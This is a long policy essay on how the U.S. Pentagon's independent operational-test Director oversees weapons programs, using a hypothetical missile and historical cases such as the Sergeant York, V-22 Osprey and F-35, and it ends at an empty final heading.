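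A storm then closes the range after 17 successful shots, and the ships are due elsewhere. Seventeen successes support a reliability of 87 percent, close enough to 90 that a Director who insists on the other five shots will look petty. Under the instruction, the Director must agree before the Navy runs a reduced test. If a change comes up during testing and the test lead cannot reach the Director's on-site representatives, the lead may go ahead but must inform the office as soon as possible. If the testers lose required data, the test remains incomplete unless the Director waives the requirement. These rules prevent the Navy from shrinking the test on its own, so all the pressure to accept fewer shots falls on the Director.

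Suppose instead that the Navy fires all 22 missiles and one misses. The program manager argues that the shot should not count because a faulty target caused the miss. If the scoring conference agrees, the Lantern has 21 successes out of 21 and a bound just under 90 percent. If the miss counts, the bound is 83 percent. The manager may well be right, but this one ruling changes the bound by about six points, and the manager's own representatives take part in it. The instruction offers some protection by having the Navy's testers and the Director's staff each analyze the data independently, so the Director can count the miss even if the conference did not.

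The manager might also propose to replace some of the live shots with computer simulation. Under Section 4171, an assessment that relies "exclusively" on computer modeling, simulation or an analysis of program documents doesn't count as the operational testing that must be complete before full production. Without this rule, a program office could meet the requirement with a computer model of its own design. The simulations that the B-52 testers' report recommended in 1980 did not exist at the time, but even if they had, they alone would not have met the requirement.

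The word "exclusively" leaves a gap, however. A test with one live shot and 10,000 simulated ones would not rely exclusively on simulation, so the Director could stop it only by finding the plan inadequate. The instruction allows simulated results to replace live data after the testers have checked the model and formally accepted it for that use, a step the Director can waive. Simulation is sometimes the only sensible choice, since the Navy cannot stage a raid by 50 enemy aircraft to see how its ships cope. But a model built before the test may leave out the faults that a live shot would expose.

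### What the report can and cannot stop

After the test, the Director reports separately on whether the test was adequate and whether the missile is effective. If the Navy fires 22 Lanterns under realistic conditions and nine miss, the Director can call the test adequate and the missile ineffective. If the Navy fires only five in calm seas, the Director may find the test inadequate even if all five hit. The missile might still be excellent, but that test would not have confirmed it.

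Tests should rarely be inadequate if the Director approved the plan, but the Navy may fail to carry out the plan, or the Director may have approved it reluctantly. A finding of inadequacy is awkward for everyone, because supporters of the Lantern can still say that it has never failed a test, though critics can object that it has never been properly tested.

The acquisition official then decides on full-rate production. Section 4171 requires the test to be completed and the report delivered before this decision, but the report does not have to be favorable. An official who reads that nine of 22 Lanterns missed may cancel the program, order repairs and another test, or immediately approve all 1,000 missiles. Congress can refuse to pay for them, but only if it takes action.

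There are good reasons not to give the Director a veto. The missile already on the ships may be worse than the Lantern, or a new enemy vessel may make a flawed weapon better than none. The acquisition official has to weigh these factors and cost, while the Director has studied mainly how the missile performs. With a veto, the Director would also share responsibility for whether each program goes ahead, and the services would have much more reason to try to influence the office. On the other hand, an official who has promoted the Lantern for ten years may find a reason to buy it whatever the test shows.

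Programs are rarely cancelled after failing an operational test. The National Research Council reported in 1998 that it knew of only four cases in the previous 12 years in which one of the largest programs was terminated and many observers considered failure in operational testing a primary reason. A system that fails usually goes back for repairs and another test. The low number of cancellations shows that the testing requirement mostly affects when and in what condition a weapon reaches full production, and only occasionally whether it gets there. It does not prove that officials ignored the Director, because fixing a weapon is often better than cancelling it.

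The law has become more demanding since 1983. The original act barred full production until the Director had reported. In October 1986, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the provision that created the live fire rules also added a separate requirement that the initial operational test be complete. Congress moved the operational testing requirement into its own section in 1989 and extended it to elements of the missile defense system in 2017.

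Section 4171 contains no general waiver of the production gate, unlike section 4172, the live fire law next to it. Under section 4172, the Secretary may waive live fire tests that would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical" if he certifies this to Congress and explains how he will evaluate the weapon instead. The President may also suspend the live fire rules in time of war or mobilization. Without such options under section 4171, a service in a hurry has more reason to look for a way to avoid the gate altogether.

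### Fielding a weapon before the gate

The gate stops full-rate production but does not stop the Navy from using the missiles it already has. If a crisis begins in the Pacific while the Lantern is still in low-rate production, the Navy may load 40 of the missiles onto destroyers before the operational test is over. Since 2006, section 4171 has required the Director to report to the Secretary and the committees "as soon as practicable" after the department decides to put a major program into operational use, or to make procurement money available for it, before the final production decision.

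This rule makes sense in a real emergency, since sailors may prefer a partly tested missile to none. But the committees receive the report after the decision, and the Director may have few results to put in it. Fielding the missile also makes it harder to act on a later bad finding, because by then crews have trained with the missile and commanders have planned around it. An operational assessment is a more limited test that may use pre-production equipment. Under the Department of Defense instruction, it can support early fielding but cannot replace the full initial test for a program on the standard route.

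The Navy can also stay in low-rate production for a long time, because Section 4171 does not limit how many units a program may build before the full-rate production decision. If the Navy buys 100 Lanterns a year at the low rate while the testers wait for targets, it will own 300 in three years without having made the decision that the Director's report is meant to inform. Officials set the planned low-rate quantity earlier in the program and, according to the National Research Council, consult the Director when they do, so the Director can at least object if the number looks too high.

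### The middle tier

Programs can avoid the gate more completely by using the middle tier of acquisition. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes it as a way to field new capabilities faster by skipping traditional acquisition steps. It has one route for rapid prototyping and another for rapid fielding. Section 4171 applies to major defense acquisition programs, a category that generally excludes middle-tier programs, however important they are. The Director can still put a middle-tier program on the oversight list, but only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts were on it in February 2026.

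A middle-tier program holds an operational demonstration instead of an initial operational test. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the demonstration may support a first decision to begin production. If the program will later move to another route, the demonstration provides only a preliminary evaluation. If the weapon is going straight into regular service, the testers must plan and run the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test. Under that rule, a Lantern on the middle tier could face the same 22 shots. But the department can rewrite the instruction, and the statute does not require production to wait for the result.

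Officials in the test office who oversee individual programs told GAO in 2026 that they worried the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live fire testing. GAO did not say that any service had done so, and these officials have an interest in keeping programs under their office's oversight. Still, the services have a clear incentive to avoid testing, and GAO asked whether Congress needs explicit requirements to ensure that the Director oversees middle-tier programs in some form. Without such requirements, a service's choice of route can determine whether the production gate applies.

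### The alternative pathway of 2025

The newest exemption is in section 218 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reprints the full text in its notes. The section directs the Secretary to create an alternative testing pathway and exempts programs on it from the initial operational test that section 4171 requires. These programs also need no test master plan, as long as the service adopts one strategy covering both developmental and operational testing and another for collecting the data. The Secretary may remove any other testing document or approval process that he considers inconsistent with the pathway.

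The Director keeps a role in the programs the office oversees and has unrestricted access to their raw test data. The Director must evaluate those data throughout each program's life, identify weaknesses in the test strategy and summarize the risks in the annual report. But the Director may not require a specific test plan or method, or make approval a condition of testing. For the Lantern, the Director could tell Congress that five shots are far too few but could not insist on 22. Section 218 does not mention the Director's power to set the number of test missiles, but that power would be hard to use without authority over the test plan.

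Section 218 also leaves unclear whether Congress must still receive the Director's report before a final decision on full production. It removes the initial operational test but does not mention the separate rule requiring that report. A Director could argue that the rule still applies to major programs and that the report should draw on whatever evidence exists. The department could answer that the report is due at the end of a test that is no longer required. Congress should clarify the rule before a program manager has to interpret it.

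The case for the new pathway is serious. A development team may change its software every few weeks, so the results of a single large test can apply to a version that nobody uses any more. The National Research Council argued in 1998 that the Pentagon should use operational testing to gather information continuously and rely less on one pass-or-fail event. More recently, GAO found that the policies for the standard and middle-tier routes, where most of the money goes, largely lacked leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The Director's access to raw data from every stage should also make it harder for a program to hide an early failure.

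But the council also warned that officials tend to approve systems with software faults, often very serious ones, because they expect to fix them during production. Continuous testing helps only if someone can stop a program that keeps producing bad test results. Under section 218 the Director can report those results, but the service decides what to test next and doesn't have to pass a checkpoint before continuing.

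The pathway also covers much more than ordinary software projects. It applies to new programs "relating to software and covered hardware", and most modern weapons relate to software in some way. Section 218 does not define "covered hardware", although another section of the same act uses a definition from the law on buying software. The Secretary may also designate any other acquisition program once he has issued guidance, which was due by mid-June 2026. The text does not limit the cost or type of program he may designate. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* described the pathway as one for "new warfighting capabilities" and did not mention software in that line.

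Senators have proposed to narrow it in section 211 of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, published as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The section would replace the phrase about software and covered hardware with a reference to programs on the formal software acquisition pathway. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026, and the majority leader moved on 24 June to bring it to the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Under the amendment, a missile like the Lantern would no longer qualify automatically just because it contains software, but the Secretary could still designate it.

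## Access to data, money and conflicts of interest

The Director can refuse a weak test plan and send Congress an unedited report, but also needs access to the test data, money for analysis, and analysts with no stake in the weapon. Sections 139 and 4171 address all three, with the strongest rules on access and the weakest on money.

### Seeing the tests and the records

Section 139, as reprinted in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, gives the Director access to all records and data in the Department of Defense "that the Director considers necessary to review". If the Lantern's seeker, the part that finds the target, failed a laboratory test two years ago, the Director decides whether that result is relevant to the operational test, even if the program manager argues that it isn't. The services must also send the Director the results of all their operational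 tests promptly, without waiting for a request.

The Director may send observers to any operational test in the department, including the preparations. Observers might see technicians replace a doubtful battery the night before, or a crew rehearse against the exact target it will face, and neither would show up in the scores. This right does not extend to the services' developmental tests. In 2008, however, Congress allowed the Director to send observers to any test by the Missile Defense Agency, which develops defenses against ballistic missiles.

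In 2018 Congress gave the Director a right of prompt access to data on any computer model that the services propose to use in operational or live fire testing, including the evidence that the model is accurate enough for that use. If the Navy wants to replace 12 of the Lantern's 22 shots with simulated ones, the Director can check how well the model predicted earlier real shots. Since December 2025 the Director has also had a right to see the services' approved test plans and strategies for independent review. This probably helps most with programs whose plans do not need the Director's approval.

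Section 139 gives the Director a right only to records "in the Department of Defense". If the Lantern's maker keeps its source code and laboratory logs on its own computers, and the Navy's contract doesn't require the company to hand them over, the Director has no right to them under that section. The program office negotiated that contract years earlier and may have saved money by asking for less data. The Director can refuse to approve the test plan until the Navy gets the missing data, but cannot give orders to the company.

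Section 139 also sets no deadline for answering a request for records and no penalty for ignoring one. A program office could stall, though this could delay a major program, which needs the Director's report before full production.

### The budget and the staff

The President's budget must include a separate statement of planned spending on the Director's activities. This makes cuts visible to Congress, although it does not prevent them. If the money were part of a larger account, a Secretary could shrink the office and few members of Congress would notice.

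Section 139 also entitles the Director to "sufficient professional staff" to carry out the duties the law prescribes. It gives no number and does not specify who decides what is sufficient. GAO found in 2026 that the employees who remained after the previous year's cuts had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. These shortages are hard to reconcile with the clause, which had not prevented the cuts.

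In December 2025 Congress added a more specific duty. The Secretary must ensure that the department's annual budget request for the office is enough for the Director to fulfill the duties in section 139. The first request since then appears in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), budget tables issued in April under the Pentagon's new name.

| Budget line, in millions of dollars | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
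|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live fire test and evaluation | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | none |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The request is two-thirds below what Congress provided for 2026. Even the first line, which was cut least, is well below the $137.8 million that the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2024) had projected for 2027.

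The tables give no reason for the drop. The Secretary could say that a smaller office costs less to run, and other accounts may pay for some of the work. But the legal standard for the request is the Director's duties, which still include monitoring all operational testing in the department. The Secretary could make a better argument from the wording of the new duty, which covers only the tasks in section 139. The Director approves test plans and reports on individual programs under section 4171, so the Secretary could argue that the duty does not extend to that work. Congress could fix this by changing "this section" to "law", the word it already uses in the clause on staff.

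In practice, Congress will have to enforce the duty itself, by questioning the Secretary or providing more than he requests. For 2026 it provided about $18 million more than the White House requested, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. A June bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) would give the office $127.4 million for the Director's "independent activities" in 2027. That is $15 million above the request but less than two-fifths of the office's 2026 funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its own bill in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

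### Help from research centers

The office has long relied on outside analysts, mainly from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). IDA runs a federally funded research and development center, a private organisation that does long-term research for a government sponsor. Before the 2025 cuts, the office had about 94 staff of its own and 100 to 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, and much of the office's money went to IDA.

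This arrangement makes sense partly because the office needs statisticians, radar engineers and submarine warfare specialists but may not need each of them full-time. A center can keep such people for decades and move them between programs. The center also doesn't build the weapons, so it has no production contract to protect.

But a center depends on its sponsor for money, and the sponsor can end a contract much more easily than it can abolish a post created by law. IDA's president told staff in June 2025 that the Pentagon was ending all of the institute's tasks for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. The office also keeps test data in a repository that IDA manages, and GAO asked whether the department needs its own. Without a department repository, an office that lost its contractor could have trouble using its past data.

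In December 2025 Congress wrote the role of research centers into section 139. The Director may hire them to help plan and monitor tests, collect and analyze data, and draft reports. The Secretary must ensure that the Director has enough money to do so. This duty is as hard to enforce as the one on the office's budget, but a Secretary will find it harder to call the centers' help an optional extra.

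The list of tasks also includes giving "technical expertise and support to program offices", which could create a conflict of interest. If an IDA analyst helped the Lantern's program office repair the seeker and then helped the Director judge whether the repaired seeker works, he would be reviewing a design he had helped to improve. Section 4171 might also bar IDA from advising the Director on the Lantern, since the institute would arguably have taken part in developing it. Congress did not say how the two provisions fit together, so the Director would be wise to assign the two jobs to separate staff.

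### Why the program pays for its own test

Under section 4171, the funds for a weapon also pay for its initial operational test. For the Lantern, the missiles alone would cost $44 million. This looks like the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditors. The company's board usually chooses the accounting firm, negotiates the fee and can hire another firm the next year, so the auditors have a reason to keep the client happy.

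The Lantern's program manager has much less control over the testers. The Navy's operational test agency runs the test regardless of the manager's wishes, and the Director decides how many missiles the test needs. If the report is damning, the manager can't take the next test to a friendlier agency. The Director's own analysts write the final verdict, and they don't depend on the program for any money because their pay comes from the office's separate account.

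The program manager still has some influence when little money is left for testing. If the Director rejects the test plan because it is underfunded, the Navy has to find the money by delaying repairs, buying fewer missiles or asking Congress for more funding. Each option will annoy people the Director has to work with.

A central fund for testing would avoid that dispute, but somebody would have to divide it among the programs, and a service might treat testing as free. A Secretary could also cut the fund for every program at once, as the 2027 request for the Director's office shows. Charging the program seems better, as long as the program cannot choose the tester or the size of the test. The services already mix the two approaches to some extent. For example, the Air Force requested $13.9 million for 2026 in a budget line for its own test agency's work on these initial tests, according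 to HigherGov's *Initial Operational Test & Evaluation*.

### Keeping the builder out of the test

Senator Roth complained in 1983 that contractors' staff sometimes carried out the tests. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code now bars employees of a major system's contractor from taking part in its initial operational test, except to do work that the Secretary plans for them to do in combat. If the Navy plans for the Lantern's maker to send technicians to repair it aboard ships in wartime, they may also repair it during the test, because a test without them would be less realistic. If the plan is for sailors to make the repairs, the technicians must stay away even when the sailors struggle.

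A service could plan for extensive contractor support to get a better test result. But it would then have to pay for that support and take civilians to war, and the Director could report that the missile works only with its maker's technicians present.

The Director also may not hire anyone to advise on testing a system if they helped develop, produce or test it for the military or another defense contractor. The ban has no time limit, so a company that designed the Lantern's battery ten years ago still cannot advise on testing the Lantern.

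The Director may waive this rule after finding in writing that the adviser has taken, or the office has imposed, enough safeguards to ensure impartiality. The department's Inspector General reviews every waiver and assesses them in a semiannual report, and the Director must describe them in the annual report, so carelessly granted waivers will leave a record. The Inspector General's review may come after the adviser starts work, and section 4171 gives no power to cancel a waiver.

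The strictest rule bars a contractor that helped develop a system from being involved "in any way" in setting the criteria for collecting data and judging performance, and the Director cannot waive it. The company that built a missile should not help define a hit, because the definition can determine whether the missile meets its requirement. Suppose 19 of 22 Lanterns hit the target ship and three explode a few meters away. The success rate is 100 percent if near misses count as successes, but 86 percent, below the Navy's requirement, if they don't.

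Congress later exempted contractors whose only role was to test the system for the federal government. Such a contractor has no stake in defending the design and may know a lot about how the system fails.

These rules deal mainly with companies. They do not stop the program manager's representatives from sitting on the scoring conference, although the program office may want a good result as much as the contractor does. They also do not cover the Director's employees who once worked for a manufacturer; general federal ethics law governs those conflicts. The ban on contractor staff applies to the initial operational test, so it seems not to apply to programs that the new alternative pathway exempts from that test.

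### When only the builders understand the system

Suppose the Lantern's seeker recognizes ships by a new method that only the eight engineers who designed it understand. Three of the 22 missiles miss the target. The engineers say that fresh paint on the target ship reflected sunlight in a way that no enemy warship would. They may be right, but their employer hopes to sell the Navy $2 billion worth of missiles.

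Operational testing measures what a weapon does, so it depends less on knowledge of the design than an engineering review would. The Director can count a missile's misses without help from its engineers. Their knowledge is more useful for explaining failures and choosing test conditions. For example, an outsider who doesn't know that the missile's seeker has trouble when the sun is low may schedule every shot for noon and not discover the problem.

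Section 4171 does not forbid the Director's staff from questioning the engineers or reading their analysis. But the legal definition of operational test and evaluation includes evaluating the results, so the ban on taking part may cover that stage too. A cautious Director would accept the engineers' explanation as evidence but keep them out of the meeting where the staff decide how much weight to give it. The staff could test the explanation by repainting the target and firing again. A few more missiles at $2 million each would cost little compared with a mistake about 1,000 of them.

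The Director could also look for an expert with less of a stake in the seeker. The exemption for government testing lets a laboratory that tested the seeker for the Navy help set the criteria, but the laboratory would still need a waiver to advise the Director under contract. A small firm that wrote part of the seeker's software would also need a waiver. The Director might require the firm to assign only people who never worked on the seeker, and have a research center check their work. Those people would be more impartial than the designers but would know less about the seeker.

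Refusing all such waivers might leave the office with impartial analysts who cannot follow the engineers' explanation, while granting them routinely would leave the designers' friends and former colleagues to judge it. Over the longer term, the best solution is for a research center to study seekers from several companies for years, so that its analysts can question the builders without having worked for them. This requires steady funding, and AI evaluators need the same kind of independent expertise when only a developer's staff know a model well. If nobody outside the company can check the engineers' account and another test is impractical, the Director can still report the three misses and say that the explanation comes from the company.

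## What happened when test findings were unwelcome

There have been arguments much like the one over the Lantern's freshly painted target ship in real programs, among the best known being the Sergeant York gun, the V-22 Osprey and the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon cancelled the gun, delayed and repaired the Osprey, and approved the F-35 for full production despite an unfavorable report.

### The Sergeant York gun

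The Sergeant York was a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, meant to protect troops near the front from helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion. To get them quickly, it began production before testing the gun in realistic conditions. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army's fixed-price options for each batch expired on set dates whether or not the gun worked, which gave officials a reason to keep ordering. Officials had early warnings of problems. GAO testified that a check test begun in November 1981 showed the contractor had not corrected known faults, and that a seven-month reliability test produced no useful results because the prototype was too faulty to test.

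In September 1984 Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, put off further production until he saw the results of new tests. Congress then authorized money for the gun, but Weinberger could release the money only if he certified that the gun met its contract specifications, according to Time magazine.

In developmental testing, which ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications, though Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. After operational testing, which ran from April to June, the Army concluded that the gun performed significantly better than the weapon it was to replace. John Krings, who had become the first Director that April, concluded that it was only marginally better than existing weapons, could not protect the troops and was too often out of action. Weinberger accepted Krings's verdict and cancelled the program on 27 August.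 By then the contractor had delivered 64 guns and the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion.

The Army resisted the cancellation. The Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986) reports that five days beforehand, senior officers and officials told Weinberger in classified meetings that an abrupt stop would be unwise and uneconomic. The Army had also objected to the test itself because pilots playing the Soviet side could hover up to six kilometers from their targets. It thought real pilots could not hit anything from that distance over the cloudy hills of Europe. Pentagon officials overruled it, Stars and Stripes (1985) reported. The Army may have had a point, since Weinberger gave the gun's failure against distant helicopters as a major reason for cancelling it. But the gun's poor availability had nothing to do with the range of the helicopters.

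Because Krings was independent, he could give Weinberger a second opinion. Weinberger used it, but he may not have needed it. Members of Congress were pressing him to cut weak programs, and a senior congressional aide told Time that cancelling the gun was vital to what remained of his credibility in Congress. With 22 specifications unmet, he would probably have struggled to certify the gun even if Krings had agreed with the Army. The 1983 law's production gate mattered little, because the Army had decided to produce the gun before the law passed.

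### The V-22 Osprey

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. The Marine Corps had wanted it for years to replace its aging helicopters. Navy testers began its operational evaluation in October 1999. In April 2000 an Osprey crashed in Arizona during an exercise, killing all 19 people on board. The pilot had descended too fast, and the aircraft may have entered vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift.

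The Navy's testers judged the Osprey effective and suitable. Philip Coyle, then the Director, used the same tests and agreed that it was effective. But on 17 November 2000 he reported that it was not suitable, mainly because it broke down too often and needed too much maintenance. He also recommended more research into vortex ring state, according to Gertler (2011), in *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft*, a history written for Congress.

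The Marine Corps replied in public on 30 November, at a press conference transcribed in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). Brigadier General James Amos said that the Navy's testers were experienced operators who understood how a new aircraft matures. He thought Coyle was unrealistic to imply that the Osprey would always need so much maintenance. He said the program had already made 118 fixes, and the share of aircraft fit to fly had risen from 57 percent during the evaluation to 73 percent in early November. He added that pilots could avoid vortex ring state by staying within the published limits.

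The argument was reasonable, since new aircraft usually become more reliable. Eleven days later another Osprey crashed, in North Carolina, killing four Marines. A hydraulic line had burst, and when the pilots tried to compensate, a software fault made the aircraft speed up and slow down violently. Coyle's finding that the aircraft was unreliable did not amount to a prediction of this failure. In January 2001 it emerged that the commander of the Osprey training squadron had admitted falsifying maintenance records. Amos had taken his 73 percent from that squadron's nine aircraft, so some of the improvement may not have been real.

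The program had also cut its earlier developmental tests of the flight controls, which included work on vortex ring state. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), the original plan had 103 test conditions, but the program cut them to 49 to save time and money, and flew only 33. It also requested 21 waivers for the operational evaluation, mostly because the aircraft had known deficiencies or could not yet do what the Marine Corps required. Coyle asked for more tests of the waived items but still called the testing adequate to support his conclusions, so the Director's approval of a test does not mean that the test covered everything.

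The Pentagon had planned to decide in December 2000 whether to begin full-rate production of the V-22. DOT&E's annual report entry *V-22 Osprey* (2003) states that the Navy first delayed the decision because of the Director's findings and delayed it again after the crash. According to a GAO account in Gertler's history, the decision meeting was still scheduled when the aircraft crashed. DOT&E has an interest in claiming credit for the delay, and the findings and the crash came so close together that nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

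Congress then passed a law holding production to the minimum sustainable rate until the Secretary certified that the Osprey was safe, reliable, maintainable and effective. The Pentagon bought 11 a year from 2002 to 2006, less than half the number once planned for 2002. Engineers rerouted the hydraulic lines and checked the flight software, and test pilots mapped the conditions that lead to vortex ring state. In the second operational evaluation, in 2005, the aircraft averaged 25 flight hours between aborted flights; the requirement was at least 17. According to DOT&E's *BLRIP Executive Summaries* (2005), the Director found the Osprey suitable, and effective in low- and medium-threat environments. The Pentagon approved full-rate production that September.

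Part of the improvement came from easier requirements. The Navy no longer required the Osprey to land safely without engine power, as a helicopter can, or to protect its occupants from chemical weapons. The Director's second report, in 2005, was favorable but still warned that the people on board would probably not survive if both engines suddenly failed below 1,600 feet in helicopter mode. Nor could a favorable report ensure that anyone would fix faults found later. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted four fatal accidents and 20 deaths since 2022, and found 28 serious or medium safety risks still unresolved, with a median age of about nine years.

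### The F-35

Operational testing of the F-35 began in 2018 and ended in September 2023. The Pentagon had expected to approve full-rate production in 2019. The main obstacle was the Joint Simulation Environment, which simulates advanced enemy defenses that the testers could not reproduce in live flights. The F-35 had to complete 64 scored runs in it, according to Defense One (2024), but the simulator took years to get ready.

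The Director finally reported in February 2024. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* summarized a redacted copy the group had obtained through a freedom of information request. The F-35 had missed all but one of its requirements for availability, reliability and maintainability. The testers often struggled to get four aircraft of the same model into the air together, and had to repeat some tests because too few were fit to fly. The Director also wrote that the American fleet's reliability and availability remained below what the services expected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024).

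In March 2024 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, considered the report and approved full-rate production, calling the F-35 the premier system for working with allied forces. The decision was legal but changed less than the term "full-rate" suggests, because the contractor had already delivered more than 990 aircraft at the "low" rate, according to Breaking Defense. By then a bad report could not keep a flawed aircraft out of service, only help the services decide what to repair and Congress decide what to pay for. When the Director's staff briefed a House subcommittee that March, Congress had already paid for aircraft for years without the final report.

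The Director's report also raised concerns about cyber defense that the program had not resolved, according to Bloomberg Law. The aircraft was already in service with several countries, and the concerns did not stop the production decision. Testers had completed only three of nine planned examinations of cyber vulnerabilities, according to a commentary in 19FortyFive, a defense news site, on a more recent assessment by the Director. The public cannot tell how serious the flaws were or whether anyone has fixed them, though publishing a list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

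### How often the testers and the services clash

The famous cases are not typical of the office's work. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the services which of the 454 programs on the oversight list between fiscal 2010 and 2014 had been in significant disputes with the Director. They named 42, or about 9 percent. Over the same period, the Director approved 620 test plans of various kinds and rejected 14 documents, some because the system was not ready for testing and one because the program had sent an old draft by mistake.

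The small number of disputes suggests that the Director seldom obstructs programs. But a Director who approved weak plans to avoid conflict would also have few disputes, so the count doesn't show whether the office was strict enough. GAO therefore examined ten of the most serious cases. It judged that the Director had valid concerns in all ten, and that most had ended or would end in the Director's favor at limited cost. Five of these cases show what the disputes were about.

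| Program | The dispute | Position in June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford-class aircraft carrier | The Navy wanted to put off a test with underwater explosions; the Director wanted it before the first ship deployed | Unresolved; testing first could delay deployment by one to six months |
| DDG-51 Flight III destroyer | The Director wanted to fire missiles at an unmanned ship carrying the new radar and combat system | Unresolved; estimated cost $320–470 million, perhaps $230 million of it recoverable |
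| F-35 | Test ranges could not imitate current enemy radars, and the program did not want to pay for better ones | The Secretary provided about $491 million from outside the program |
| Paladin howitzer | The Director thought the crew had too little protection from roadside bombs | The Army had to develop armor kits |
| Joint Assault Bridge | The Army planned to lay and recover the bridge 36 times; the Director wanted at least 65 | The Army planned at least 66 |

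In the howitzer case, the Army had responded to the Director's concern by rewriting its plans so that the howitzer would travel only on routes already cleared of most bombs. The Director pointed to recent combat experience and recommended armor for the underside. The acquisition chief agreed and ordered the Army to develop and test it. The first five kits were to cost about $1.6 million.

The carrier and destroyer disputes were harder to resolve. The Director wanted to find weaknesses before sailors went to war, while the Navy had a limited budget and too few carriers. Both positions were reasonable, and the Director could not settle the disputes alone. By DOT&E's account, only these two disputes and the one over the F-35 needed a decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense.

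### Whether testing delays programs

The services complained to GAO mostly about delays. Officials said approvals took too long, and that the Director's junior staff sometimes agreed to a plan that senior staff then rejected. A program approaching a big decision can lose its place on a test range while it waits for approval.

Testing itself is fairly cheap. In 2011 the Director's office reviewed 78 programs and estimated that operational testing added an average of about 1 percent to acquisition costs, or $100 million for a $10 billion program. But this estimate comes from the office that orders the tests, and it probably leaves out most of the cost of delays.

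The critics also have a point about duplication. The Army wanted to reuse results from live fire tests of the Abrams tank for its assault bridge, which sits on an Abrams chassis. The Director refused because the bridge vehicle had a different crew size and center of gravity. That was probably right in this case, but the National Research Council found in 1998 that evaluators rarely used developmental results to judge whether a system was ready, and that they had no well-kept database of past tests. Programs may therefore have paid for larger tests than they needed.

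The Navy and the Director disagreed over whether to judge the P-8A patrol aircraft by its original requirements. About a month before the aircraft's operational test, the Navy postponed wide-area submarine search to a later version. The Director still reported that the aircraft could not do all the submarine hunting in its original plan, which Navy officials thought unfair. The Director replied, in effect, that the Navy had never changed the plan and that wide-area search was a key reason for buying the aircraft. The Director also withheld the report needed for full production until the Navy agreed to a proper test of the later version. The Navy agreed in time to keep its schedule, but a less careful Director could use the same tactic to hold up a good aircraft.

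More often, the Director was the one questioning the requirements, which were part of the dispute in five of GAO's ten cases. For several programs, the Director thought a weapon could meet its written requirements and still fail at its mission, as the Sergeant York had failed despite meeting most of its specifications.

Defenders of the office say that most delays come from the problems that tests reveal. The case of a Marine Corps helmet shows that blame can be hard to assign. Program officials said the helmet was delayed by about 12 months and cost an extra $2 million, partly because the Director had introduced a new testing standard shortly before the first test. But a manufacturing change then weakened the helmet, and it failed a small-arms test. The Director attributed most of the delay to the manufacturer's problems and to extra tests that the program had chosen to run.

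The best general evidence favors the testers' defenders. In 2011 the under secretary for acquisition, whose own officials were among those complaining, commissioned an independent assessment of the testers. It found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, cost or delay. It also found tension between testers and programs, and recommended raising disagreements earlier.

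The F-35 is an important exception. Its full-rate production decision came four years late, mostly because the test simulator was not ready rather than because testing had found new faults in the aircraft. The factory kept building aircraft during the delay, so people who wanted testing to come before production had much more reason to complain than people who wanted fast production.

Earlier testing would help both sides. In its fiscal 2014 report, DOT&E stated that only about one-third of the programs tested that year revealed no significant new or continuing problem. About half of the newly found effectiveness problems needed realistic conditions to expose them, so developmental testers could have found the other half sooner, when repairs are cheaper. A later DOT&E annual report justified an operational assessment before low-rate production by citing the $58 billion the Pentagon had spent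 over two decades on programs it eventually cancelled. Earlier tests would not have saved all that money, since the Pentagon also cancels programs for lack of funds or because the threat changes.

### The missing comparison

Nobody has compared similar weapons with and without an independent Director. Since 1983 the office has overseen nearly all the largest programs, and weapons outside its oversight are usually smaller or simpler. A before-and-after comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the weapons, the threats and the buying rules changed.

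Cancellations are also a poor measure of the office's effect. The National Research Council linked four canceled programs to failed operational tests: the Sergeant York, the Aquila drone, the ASPJ aircraft jammer and the ADATS air defense missile. The office may have had more effect on contractors and program managers who fixed faults because they knew a test was coming. The council conjectured that contractors would leave more problems unresolved if they did not face a production decision after the test. That seems plausible, but when someone fixes a fault before the test, there is no record of why they fixed it.

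The closest thing to a comparison comes from the Sergeant York and the Osprey, where the service and the Director separately assessed the same operational tests. In both cases, the service reached the more favorable verdict. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and these are famous partly because the evaluators disagreed. But in both, a Secretary who heard only from the service would have been told that the weapon was ready or nearly ready.

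## How the office was cut in 2025 while the law stood

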